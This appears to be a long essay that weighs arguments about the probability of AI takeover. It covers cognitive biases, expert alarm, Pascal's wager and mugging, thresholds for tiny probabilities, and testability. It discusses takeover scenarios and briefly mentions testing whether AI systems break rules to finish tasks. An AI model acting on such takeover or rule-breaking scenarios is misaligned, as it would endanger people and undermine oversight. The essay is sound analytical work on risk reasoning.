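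Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a statement's probability by how well it fits the description. "Feminist bank teller" sounds more like Linda than "bank teller" does. Ease of recall has a similar effect. When the researchers asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" four pages of a novel would contain, the median estimate was 13.4. Another group's median estimate was 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, which include all the "ing" words.

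A common objection is that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, describes a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements. "Feminist bank teller" still got the better average rank, 3.3 against 4.4. Yudkowsky adds an experiment with real money, where misreading is also unlikely. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students bet on which sequence would turn up in 20 rolls. Of these, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green. But whenever the longer sequence turns up, the shorter one has turned up too, so the shorter bet can't be worse.

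The same thing happens with forecasts. Professional analysts at a congress gave a higher probability to "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the superpowers in 1983 than another group gave to the suspension alone. Adding the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the story more coherent but less probable. Business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while other groups would pay $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip.

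Vivid stories about an AI takeover can make readers overestimate the probability of the events described. Cegłowski quotes a scene from Bostrom's book in which tiny factories appear simultaneously on every square metre of the globe and produce nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5% and thinks that one takeover in a hundred would happen like this. The scene's probability is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. If the reader gives the scene itself 5% because it is vivid, the estimate is a hundred times too high. But a critic who rules out the scene as ridiculous lowers the chance of a takeover only from 5% to 4.95%.

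Some kinds of detail should make people more confident. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, recalls that when Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would be fissionable and how a runaway reaction would follow. Those details were reasons to believe that a bomb was possible, whereas a mosquito-like missile only makes the story more vivid. Nielsen agrees that it is reasonable to ask for a similarly detailed argument about superintelligence, but he sees two obstacles. People today can't describe a route to extinction that takes superhuman intelligence to find, and anyone who thinks of a convincing route has good reason not to publish it. These obstacles may explain why nobody has produced the argument, but they would exist even if there were no danger, so they are not evidence of danger.

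Yudkowsky thinks the way people judge combined probabilities also leads them to underestimate the risk of extinction, which could happen in any of several ways. People tend to overestimate the chance that all of a set of events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven happen only 48% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, at least one happens 52% of the time. He warns that reassurances can be too detailed too. "Don't worry, because of A, B, C, D and E" is weak comfort if the failure of any one would lead to disaster.

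Dull disaster scenarios may get too little attention. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) write that fiction favors catastrophes that engage readers over the most plausible ones. Bostrom calls this the "good-story bias" and warns that it can make boring scenarios seem too far-fetched to take seriously.

### Futures that sound absurd

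People also make the opposite mistake of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds absurd, which is sometimes called the absurdity heuristic. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off" and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen points out that Leahy was no fool and had taught physics and chemistry. Anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it obviously impossible to destroy a city by bringing two inert lumps of material together. In an older example from Beard and Torres, scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons.

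Such anecdotes need some care because people choose them after learning how things turned out. Yudkowsky describes an experiment about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could cause a flood if it became blocked. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Among people who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Asking a third group to avoid hindsight made little difference, and 56% still found the city negligent. Hindsight probably makes Leahy look more foolish than he deserved to look in 1945. Nobody keeps a list of the absurd warnings that people were right to ignore, so the anecdotes don't show how often absurd-sounding claims come true.

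Cegłowski argues for trusting one's sense of the absurd. He imagines visitors in strange robes who argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will arrive in two years. One can take the "inside view" and assess their arguments, or the "outside view" and consider what sort of people they are and how claims like theirs usually turn out. He would stay sceptical even if he couldn't find the flaw. This is sensible because a clever speaker can make a bad argument hard to answer. But the outside view depends on putting the claim in the right category. Leahy got the atomic bomb wrong because he put it in the category of explosives, which he knew well.

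Unfamiliar dangers are easy to neglect even when they don't sound absurd. Yudkowsky cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to prepare only for floods as bad as the worst recent one. Where governments built dams and levees, floods became rarer, but people took fewer precautions and average yearly damage rose. He suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

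Another of his examples suggests that media coverage can make people overestimate a risk. People's errors in judging how common different causes of death are correlated strongly with how selectively two newspapers reported those deaths (0.85 and 0.89). No one has lived through an AI takeover, which could make people underestimate the risk, but many have seen one in films and read about the danger in the news, which could make them overestimate it. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger for AI.

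### Sympathy with beings who do not exist yet

Bostrom has written two essays that appeal to sympathy with future beings. "Letter from Utopia" is a letter to a present-day human from a posthuman who might be that person's future self. The posthuman describes how good its life is and asks the reader to help make it happen. "Astronomical Waste" is a drier paper about the enormous number of good lives that are lost if people delay settling space. It concludes that avoiding extinction matters even more than speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives rather than some. Cegłowski quotes a similar passage from Bostrom's book, in which each future life's happiness is "a single teardrop of joy" and the tears fill the Earth's oceans again and again.

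Sympathy can help people judge how much an outcome matters in an expected-value calculation, and someone who feels none for future people may overlook part of what is at stake. Yudkowsky observes that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about extinction and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. If they change their minds after imagining the individuals who would die, sympathy has corrected their judgment of how bad extinction would be.

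Whether the same applies to beings who may never exist is disputed. Some hold that a happy life that never begins is a loss, while others hold that nobody has lost anything because there is nobody to be worse off. The letter makes this disagreement easy to miss because it is written in the voice of a merely possible person, so refusing the request feels like abandoning someone. It is also a foreshortened conditional in Nordmann's sense, because the writer speaks as though the posthuman future had already arrived.

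The prospect that a posthuman would enjoy life doesn't make it more likely to exist. People's wishes can affect the future indirectly, by influencing what they fund and build, so a forecaster may count widespread enthusiasm for a posthuman future as evidence that someone will attempt it. The forecaster then has reason to find out how many people share that enthusiasm and how much power they have, rather than rely on having been moved by the letter.

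Some evidence suggests that sympathy does not explain much of the disagreement about AI. *Why They Disagree* used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory, and the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One weakness of the method is that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them.

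### When an expert's alarm is evidence

Sympathy with alarmed experts raises a different problem, because experts' beliefs can be evidence about what is probable. Nielsen, who used to work on AI, calls his conflict about it "sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers and taking his book on neural networks offline. Few readers will doubt his sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong.

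An expert's alarm is evidence of danger only if the expert would be more likely to feel it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose that 60% of the experts in a field would be alarmed if a danger were real, and 20% if it were not. Alarm is then three times as likely if the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 3). Someone who gave the danger a 5% probability and then heard from one randomly chosen expert who was alarmed should raise that probability to about 14%. If 50% of the experts would be alarmed even without a real danger, the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises to about 6%. The strength of the expert's feeling matters only to the extent that a real danger would produce stronger feelings than an imaginary one.

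Alarm is stronger evidence when it comes from people who have information or skills that others lack, and who would have said so if the evidence had been reassuring. It is weaker when people entered a field because they were already alarmed, or took their view from one another, which is also a problem for surveys of experts. An expert's lack of alarm needs the same scrutiny. In the first example above, learning that an expert is not alarmed should lower the credence from 5% to about 2.6%.

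Expertise also has limits. Nielsen suspects that professions acquire different intuitions over thousands of hours of training. Physicists and chemists develop a feeling for how much destructive potential may be hidden in the physical world, and economists develop one for scarcity. If he is right, a physicist's alarm is better evidence about whether a catastrophic technology is possible than about whether a company could afford to develop it. Cegłowski notes that physicists had good reason to be confident that an atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere, because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well. No theory of how a superintelligence would behave is as well established, so both alarm and calm about it depend much more on personal judgment.

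### Explaining why people believe

Critics who distrust that judgment often try to explain where it comes from. Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a religion for people who don't believe in God, with an all-powerful being who may save or damn humanity, a sense of urgency, and a need for money. He adds that enthusiasts gain credibility among themselves by holding outlandish ideas, and that the enormous stakes let programmers see their work as the most important in the world. He compares them to children in a tent who mistake their own shadows for monsters, because they imagine a superintelligence that schemes for power much as ambitious people in their industry do.

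Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, also uses the language of religion. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, compares believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members prayed for the return of the aircraft that had dropped goods on their islands during the Second World War. But his case is mostly about evidence. He argues that a takeover depends on five unsupported assumptions, such as that intelligence has a single scale and can increase without limit. If he is right, that is a good reason for doubt, and calling the belief a myth doesn't strengthen it. Kelly also concedes that the probability is above zero and that the threat is worth considering. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some research but shouldn't guide the rest of policy. He and the defenders therefore disagree partly about how large the probability is.

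The historical part of these explanations is at least partly true. Beard and Torres, both researchers in the field, say that its first wave in the early 2000s grew out of an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, including the hope that technology would take people beyond present human limits. They also say that reading speculative fiction early in life strongly influenced many of the field's scholars.

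Defenders can explain disbelief in similar ways. People would rather not think that the world may end, and those who have spent their careers on AI would rather not think that their work is dangerous. Companies that sell AI also profit when customers believe it is safe. Nielsen considers such an explanation for John Carmack, a well-known programmer who refuses to consider whether science will one day give small groups a cheap and simple way to cause catastrophe. He decides that Carmack is too honest for motivated reasoning to be likely, and attributes the difference to training. Commercial interest is an awkward explanation anyway, since critics of AI hype say that companies also gain from stories of doom. If the same motive can produce both warnings and reassurances, pointing to it doesn't show which are true.

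The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a story in which people use the powers of nature to cause unprecedented destruction. Someone who learned to fear such weapons from Wells would have had a poor reason for the fear, but the weapons were built about thirty years after the book came out.

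An explanation does weaken a belief when it shows that people would have held it whether or not it was true. In the earlier example, an expert's alarm raised the credence from 5% to 14%. If a love of science fiction would have made the expert equally alarmed in a safe world, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The credence should then return to 5% rather than drop to zero, because the explanation removes evidence for the danger without adding any against it. Similarly, showing that an optimist is paid to be optimistic cancels the reassurance but is not evidence of danger.

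Where an idea came from matters mainly when others can't check the argument for themselves. Anyone can examine the orthogonality thesis step by step, so it makes no difference whether Bostrom got the idea from philosophy, religion or a novel. But if someone says "I think there is a 20% chance of takeover" and can't explain how they reached that figure, listeners have to trust the speaker's judgment, and it is fair to ask what shaped it.

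## Does the comparison with Pascal's wager hold?

Someone who cannot explain how they arrived at a 20% chance of AI takeover may answer that the exact figure hardly matters, because with everyone's life at stake even 0.02% would justify action. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which few people accept. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what is wrong with the wager and whether arguments about AI share that flaw.

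### The wager as a decision table

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, asked what a rational person should do when nobody can prove that God exists. The possible results are:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Eternal happiness, with infinite value | A small loss, such as time spent at services |
| Don't believe | No eternal happiness, and perhaps eternal punishment | A small gain |

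Let p be the probability that God exists and c the cost of a religious life. The expected value of believing is

p × ∞ − (1 − p) × c = ∞

for any p above zero. A chance of one in a trillion gives the same result as a chance of one in two, so the believer needs no evidence beyond whatever stops p from being zero.

The best-known objection is that the table leaves out other possible gods. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on tiny probabilities, Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If we add a column for Professor God, disbelief also has infinite expected value and the table no longer favours either row. In the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan points out that choosing Christianity would not solve the problem, because many of its branches believe that members of the others are going to hell.

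A 10% chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. So even if the Christian God is much more likely than Professor God, betting on him doesn't have a higher expected value, as it would if the payoffs were finite.

The philosopher Alan Hájek raised an objection that works even if there is only one possible god. If a person tosses a coin and decides to believe only if it lands heads, the expected value is ½ × p × ∞, where p is the probability that the god exists. That is still infinite. It is also infinite for someone who will believe only after winning a lottery, or who goes out for a beer and might come home a believer. Every plan that leaves some chance of belief has the same infinite expected value as believing now, so the wager gives nobody a reason to prefer believing now.

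Hájek's objection works only if the payoff is infinite. If a reward is worth 1,000, a coin toss for it is worth 500, so taking the reward outright is better. Arguments about AI usually count lives, which are finite in number, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The many-gods objection still applies in a weaker form, because a measure meant to prevent a disaster could also cause one.

### A mugger who promises finite rewards

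Yudkowsky asked whether a finite payoff could cause the same trouble. In his example, a stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

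The threat is almost certainly a lie, but multiplying the stakes by the probability that it is true doesn't do much to solve the problem. One standard way of assigning starting probabilities lowers a hypothesis's probability for each extra piece of information needed to state it. Stating "3↑↑↑↑3 people" takes hardly more information than stating "a million people", so the probability falls only a little while the number of people at stake becomes vastly larger.

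Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but that he had no satisfactory solution. A human would dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried that a machine programmed to maximise expected value would pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) made the problem easier to follow by using smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal: if Pascal hands over the 10 livres in his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with ten times as much. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, and Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. His defence is sensible because the mugger is less likely to be able to keep a bigger promise.

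The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

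and Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected value, gives up his wallet.

Pascal's earlier defence fails here because someone who can grant any number of days could grant 1,000 quadrillion as easily as 10 quadrillion. Pascal could keep his wallet if his credence dropped a hundredfold whenever the promise grew a hundredfold, but he would need a reason for it to drop that fast.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) sequel to the dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected values. This is good advice for anyone who has calculated an expected value from made-up numbers. Brennan describes a related problem called the optimizer's curse. If a hundred charities would each save 10 lives, but rough estimates range from 1 to 100, a donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate will expect to save 100 lives and save only 10. The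 disappointment is likely to be larger when the estimates are rougher, so a speculative project that looks spectacular deserves a bigger correction than a well-studied one that looks good.

### Why critics see the same trick in AI

The computer scientist Nick Szabo calls arguments of this kind "Pascal's scams". He means movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. In a passage reposted in *Probability* (2013), he writes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion would seem to justify up to $1 million worth of effort. But outside a lottery, he says, people usually arrive at such a low probability because their evidence is poor, and poor evidence can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 billion. At 1 in 1 billion, the same prize justifies only $1 worth of effort.

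Szabo's real complaint is therefore that the probability is ungrounded. He adds that new evidence is as likely to divide such a probability by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor. This can't be right for someone whose probabilities are consistent. If a person at 1 in 1,000 expected, with equal chances, to end up at 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, the average would be about 1 in 20, and they should already believe that. To stay at 1 in 1,000, they must think the drop is a hundred times more likely than the rise. Szabo partly corrects this by saying that, given human imagination and bias, a fall is more likely. If so, most dangers of this kind will look less likely once someone investigates them, although an occasional one will turn out to be serious.

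In an online discussion of the post *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a commenter who appears to be Szabo himself explains why asteroid impact is probably not a Pascal's scam. Astronomers can compute the odds from data on orbits, and engineers can simulate ways of deflecting an asteroid and, if necessary, test them. Further observation makes the estimate more reliable, and the commenter approves of most of the money having gone into it. Most futuristic threats, including a "robot apocalypse", fail these tests because people can imagine almost infinitely many of them and have no way to tell which deserve attention.

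The same commenter thought general AI was highly unlikely to have extreme consequences, arguing that specialised algorithms are generally far superior to general ones. The discussion dates from around 2012, and the general-purpose language models released since are evidence against that forecast. The tests are still reasonable, however, and AI does worse on them than asteroids do.

More recently, Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, made the accusation in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He had shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing prize for his work on deep learning and now runs LawZero, an initiative to develop safe and open AI. According to Doctorow, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of AI becoming superhuman and doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not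 to take precautions. Doctorow saw this as Pascal's wager with AI in place of God, and he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion, and that if another $2 trillion or $3 trillion brings no superintelligence, enthusiasts can always say that more was needed.

That is a good question for investors who keep paying for bigger machines. It applies less clearly to Bengio, who is asking for protection against what they may build and could stop worrying if they failed for good. A version of the question does apply to him, but it is about testing, namely how many uneventful years should pass before he lowers his estimate.

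Doctorow also reports that Bengio is "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman. The wager is meant for people who think the outcome is unlikely, so someone that certain doesn't need it. If Doctorow reports him accurately, Bengio argues both that the danger is likely and that its possibility alone is enough to require action. Only the second argument resembles the wager, and someone who rejects it still has to deal with the first. Doctorow rejects the first too, because he doesn't think present techniques will lead to intelligence, so he and Bengio disagree about P(B), the chance that anyone builds the machine.

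The comparison looks like this when we take the features separately:

| | The wager | The mugging | Arguments about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Infinite | Finite, but as large as the mugger likes | 8 billion lives, or vastly more if future people count |
| Probability needed | Anything above zero | Tiny | Tiny for some advocates, at least 1% for many |
| Grounds for it | Bare possibility | The mugger's word | Disputed arguments and expert judgment |
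| What could go wrong | Another god punishes belief | The mugger is lying | Precautions do nothing or make things worse |

An advocate who says "even if the chance is one in a trillion, look at the stakes" is making the same argument as Pascal's mugger. Brennan, who takes AI risk seriously, calls people who reason this way about the very long-term future "very silly".

### Is 10% a Pascalian number?

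While preparing an article, Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said the chance was 1 in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. Brennan compares these probabilities to the chance of getting free ice cream at a library that gives it away one day a week, when you can't remember which day. That chance is 1 in 7, which nobody would call infinitesimal.

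Brennan's own guess is about 1%. People plan for much smaller chances than that. Airline pilots, for example, train for engine failures, although most flights never have one. If a 1% risk of a serious accident is a good reason to redesign an aeroplane, it would be strange to call a 1% risk of extinction too small to think about.

This answers anyone who accepts the 1% or 10% and still calls the argument Pascalian, but not Szabo, who doubts that the numbers mean anything. A commenter on Szabo's post similarly argues that when an organisation claims a risk is high, a listener who isn't convinced can still rate it very low, and for that listener the request for help is Pascalian.

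How low can the listener go? Suppose that she gives the experts only a 1 in 20 chance of being right that the risk is 10%, and thinks that otherwise it is one in a million. Her overall estimate is

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.005

or half a per cent. If she trusts them at only 1 in 1,000, she still gets about 1 in 10,000. To reach one in a million or less, she has to be extremely confident that the experts are wrong, which is hard to justify about a technology that nobody has seen.

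But the same calculation can make almost any prophecy seem worth taking seriously. Suppose a preacher announces that the world will certainly end on Friday. A listener who gives him a 1% chance of knowing what he is talking about ends up with a 1% chance of doom. The listener is wrong to give him that 1% merely to be modest, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have been wrong every time. Whether AI researchers have earned more trust depends on what their 5% or 10% is based on, and calling the figure "an ordinary probability" doesn't show that they have.

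### The difference an action makes

Even a well-founded 10% probability of disaster would not be enough to reject the comparison with Pascal's wager. A gamble is Pascalian when taking it has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, however likely the disaster is. Suppose astronomers discover a comet with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth next year, and a man offers to turn it aside by ringing a bell, for a fee of $50. Paying him would be foolish despite the high risk, because ringing the bell would almost certainly make no difference.

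People on both sides overlook the difference between the size of the risk and how much one person can change it. Defenders say that AI risk can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high, but this refers only to the baseline risk. In a comment on Brennan's essay, a reader who works in AI safety gives a stronger form of the accusation, which is that a typical person can change the risk only by a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk itself is larger than that.

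Invented figures make the difference clear. Let the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone be 5%, and suppose that a programme of research and regulation would remove a tenth of it. The risk falls from 5% to 4.5%, so the marginal effect is half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the programme saves 40 million lives in expectation. Now suppose that one person does a millionth of the work and produces a millionth of the effect. The chance that this person makes the difference is

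0.05 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.000000005

or 1 in 200 million, and the expected number of lives saved is 40.

| Baseline risk | Share of it that the programme removes | Marginal effect of the programme | Marginal effect of one person | Expected lives saved by one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One tenth | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
| 5% | One millionth | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 trillion | 0.0004 |
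| 0.1% | One half | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 4 |

The bottom row has a baseline fifty times lower than the middle row, yet one person's work there saves 10,000 times as many lives in expectation. The baseline alone therefore doesn't show whether an action is worthwhile.

The table also helps to explain why people misunderstand each other when they argue about whether a programme is Pascalian. A government deciding whether to run the programme in the top row faces odds of 1 in 200, which few people would call a Pascal's mugging. A student deciding whether to join it faces odds of 1 in 200 million, which is more like buying a lottery ticket.

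Voting suggests the student should not give up too quickly. Suppose that 20 million people vote in a close election and that each has a 1 in 20 million chance of deciding the result. If the better government is worth $500 to each of 30 million residents, it is worth $15 billion, and one vote is worth $750 in expectation. In a country ten times the size, the chance of deciding the election is ten times smaller, but ten times as many people benefit, so a vote is still worth $750. Someone who refuses to vote because the chance is tiny ignores how many people would benefit.

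*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar point about AI. Its author recalls hearing that nobody should work on AI risk because any individual has a low chance of preventing extinction. The author replies that this can't be right. In the example above, a million people could each correctly say that their own share is 1 in 200 million. If they all stayed at home for that reason, they would give up all 40 million lives.

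The analogy with voting has limits. A vote has a known effect on the total, but nobody knows whether a millionth of the research produces a millionth of the benefit. The first few researchers may find most of what can be found, so that the next one adds much less than an equal share. Or the problem may be insoluble, in which case all their work adds nothing. The mathematics of voting shows that small contributions can add up, but it doesn't show that research on AI contributes anything.

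Work on AI safety might also do harm, whereas a vote for the better candidate can't help the worse one. Research that makes AI easier to control could also make it more profitable and speed up its development. A strict law in one country could leave the lead to a less careful one. This is a finite version of the many-gods objection. If the student has a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 1 in 250 million chance of causing it, the net effect is only 1 in a billion and the expected benefit falls from 40 lives to 8. If the chance of causing it is 1 in 150 million, the student should do something else. Probabilities this small are very hard to estimate, so it may be difficult to tell whether the net effect is positive.

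Another comment in the discussion of Szabo's post shows how to compare such projects without relying on enormous stakes. If human survival is immensely valuable, it is just as valuable when people save it from an asteroid or an engineered disease as when they save it from AI. The size of the stakes therefore gives no reason to favor an AI project over the others, and the projects should be compared by how much they reduce the risk per dollar. The commenter says that a search for asteroids costing roughly $100 million has located over 90% of those large enough to cause a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

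### Treating tiny chances as zero

One reason for wanting a rule that ignores very small probabilities is that, without it, they can take over ordinary life. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger whose story involves no magic. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that a brewery that also makes vaccines could stop the plague but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy him a pint.

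Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. If it is real, he gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, so the overall chance is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any time, 10 quadrillion people could still live, so the pint saves 10 lives in expectation.

The mugger then tells Pascal that every decision he makes will be like this. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly danger for the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might irritate some future leader. He hopes that such stories cancel out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and that with so much at stake, the smallest difference decides where Pascal must shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia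 of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* cites Balfour's dialogue for the worry that maximising expected value may give implausible weight to small chances of outcomes such as extinction.

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, have defended treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Pascal could then refuse to hand over his wallet, or anything else, for a minuscule chance of an enormous reward.

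The obvious difficulty is choosing the threshold. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that philosophers have argued a great deal about how to respond to muggings but comparatively little about where a principled threshold would lie. Even a threshold as low as one in a million can rule out sensible precautions. If the chance of dying on a single short drive is 1 in 5 million, a driver with that threshold would never fasten a seat belt, even though the risk adds up to about 1% over 50,000 drives. The driver could apply the threshold to a lifetime of driving instead, but then the answer depends on how we group the trips, which the rule leaves unspecified.

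The same problem arises with people. If each of the million workers in the earlier example applies a threshold of one in a million, all of them ignore their own share and the programme never happens. If they apply the threshold to the whole group, their combined effect is 1 in 200 and they should all go to work. The result also depends on how finely someone divides a danger. An AI takeover could happen in many ways, and a critic who splits it into 100,000 detailed scenarios may find that each has a probability below one in a million, even if the total probability is 5%.

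Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that even if someone solved these problems, any way of dealing with such gambles would have an unattractive consequence. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving vastly more. The extra risk is tiny and the gain is huge, so you take the gamble. You then get another offer, with a chance 0.1% smaller than the last and a vastly larger number of lives. If you keep accepting such offers, after about 13,800 steps you will have exchanged 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number. If you carry on, the chance can become as small as you like. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

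You can avoid it by refusing one of the offers. But then there is some chance of saving some number of lives that you would not trade for a chance 0.1% smaller of saving any number, however large. They call this timidity. For example, if you ignore chances below one in a million, you must prefer a chance of exactly one in a million of saving ten people to a chance of 0.999 in a million of saving everyone who will ever live. The only other way to avoid it is to say that each offer is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

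Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible. I may be foolish to give the mugger my wallet, but every general rule that lets me keep it also has implausible consequences.

A government deciding on a programme with a marginal effect of 1 in 200 does not need to resolve the paradox, because any plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities is far lower than that.

### How large are the stakes?

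Pascal's descendant in Balfour's dialogue finds a better reply than a threshold. Even if the pint stops the plague, humanity may die out later from some other cause, so he has not secured the whole billion years. He puts the chance of a later extinction at 99% and divides the value of the pint by a hundred, from 10 lives to 0.1. (The mugger converts this into 200 days of life, although a tenth of a 20,000-day life is 2,000 days.)

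Dividing by a hundred is too crude, because people would still live good lives before the later extinction. If the 99% risk is spread evenly over the billion years, humanity lasts for about a fifth of that time on average, and the pint is worth about two lives. But if the risk is 1% in every century, humanity can expect only about 100 more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 100 billion lives instead of 10 quadrillion, so the pint is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, or two days of life.

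The philosopher David Thorstad counts the neglect of this background risk among the mistakes that people make in the "moral mathematics" of existential risk. The correction has a surprising effect on the programme in the earlier example. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

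which comes to 19v when r is 5%. Surviving the present century is worth 20v, which is v for the century itself and 19v for what follows. In general it is worth v ÷ r. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 5% or 50%. A higher risk in every century means a larger danger now but a shorter expected future, and the two effects balance.

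A calculation that ignores later dangers would assume that surviving this century secures all 10 million centuries in a billion years. The programme would then be worth 0.005 × 10,000,000v, or 50,000v. Accounting for later dangers reduces this to 0.1v, which is 500,000 times less. At a billion lives per century, the expected benefit falls from 50 trillion lives to 100 million.

Defenders can reply that the risk won't stay the same. Perhaps this century is unusually dangerous and humanity will be much safer once it has learned to control AI. If the risk fell from 5% in this century to 0.01% in each later one, surviving this century would be worth about 10,000v and the programme about 50v, 500 times the corrected figure. But this reply depends on a forecast of how safe people will be thousands of years from now, which is even harder to support than a forecast about AI in this century.

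Someone who distrusts all such forecasts can leave future generations out of the calculation. The programme would still save the 40 million lives already calculated for people alive today. That is more than enough to justify a large public effort, if the baseline risk really is about 5% and the programme would remove a tenth of it.

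## Can the scenarios be tested?

The 5% in that calculation was only an illustration. According to premise 2 of the charge, nobody can give a much better estimate, because no test could move an extreme scenario from possible to probable. Whether this is true depends on the claim being tested, and an AI takeover scenario usually contains several claims.

Some claims cannot be tested. If someone says a superintelligence already exists and will never reveal itself, no observation could count for or against the claim, so critics can fairly ignore it.

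Other claims have a decisive test that nobody should carry out. Building a superintelligence with present methods would show whether it kills everyone, but if it did, nobody would be left to record the result. The claim that a superintelligence would be harmless has the same test, so optimists cannot prove it safely either.

Most scenarios depend on claims that researchers can start to check now. For example, they can measure how much AI systems speed up AI research, and test whether the systems break rules when doing so helps them finish a task. The results can't settle whether a takeover will happen, but they can give people reason to think it more or less probable.

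### Falsifiability and forecasts

Many people who call the scenarios unscientific have in mind a rule associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. This means that some possible observation would contradict it. For example, one black swan contradicts "all swans are white". The rule works badly for a forecast such as "there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover by 2100", because neither a takeover nor the absence of one would contradict the forecast.

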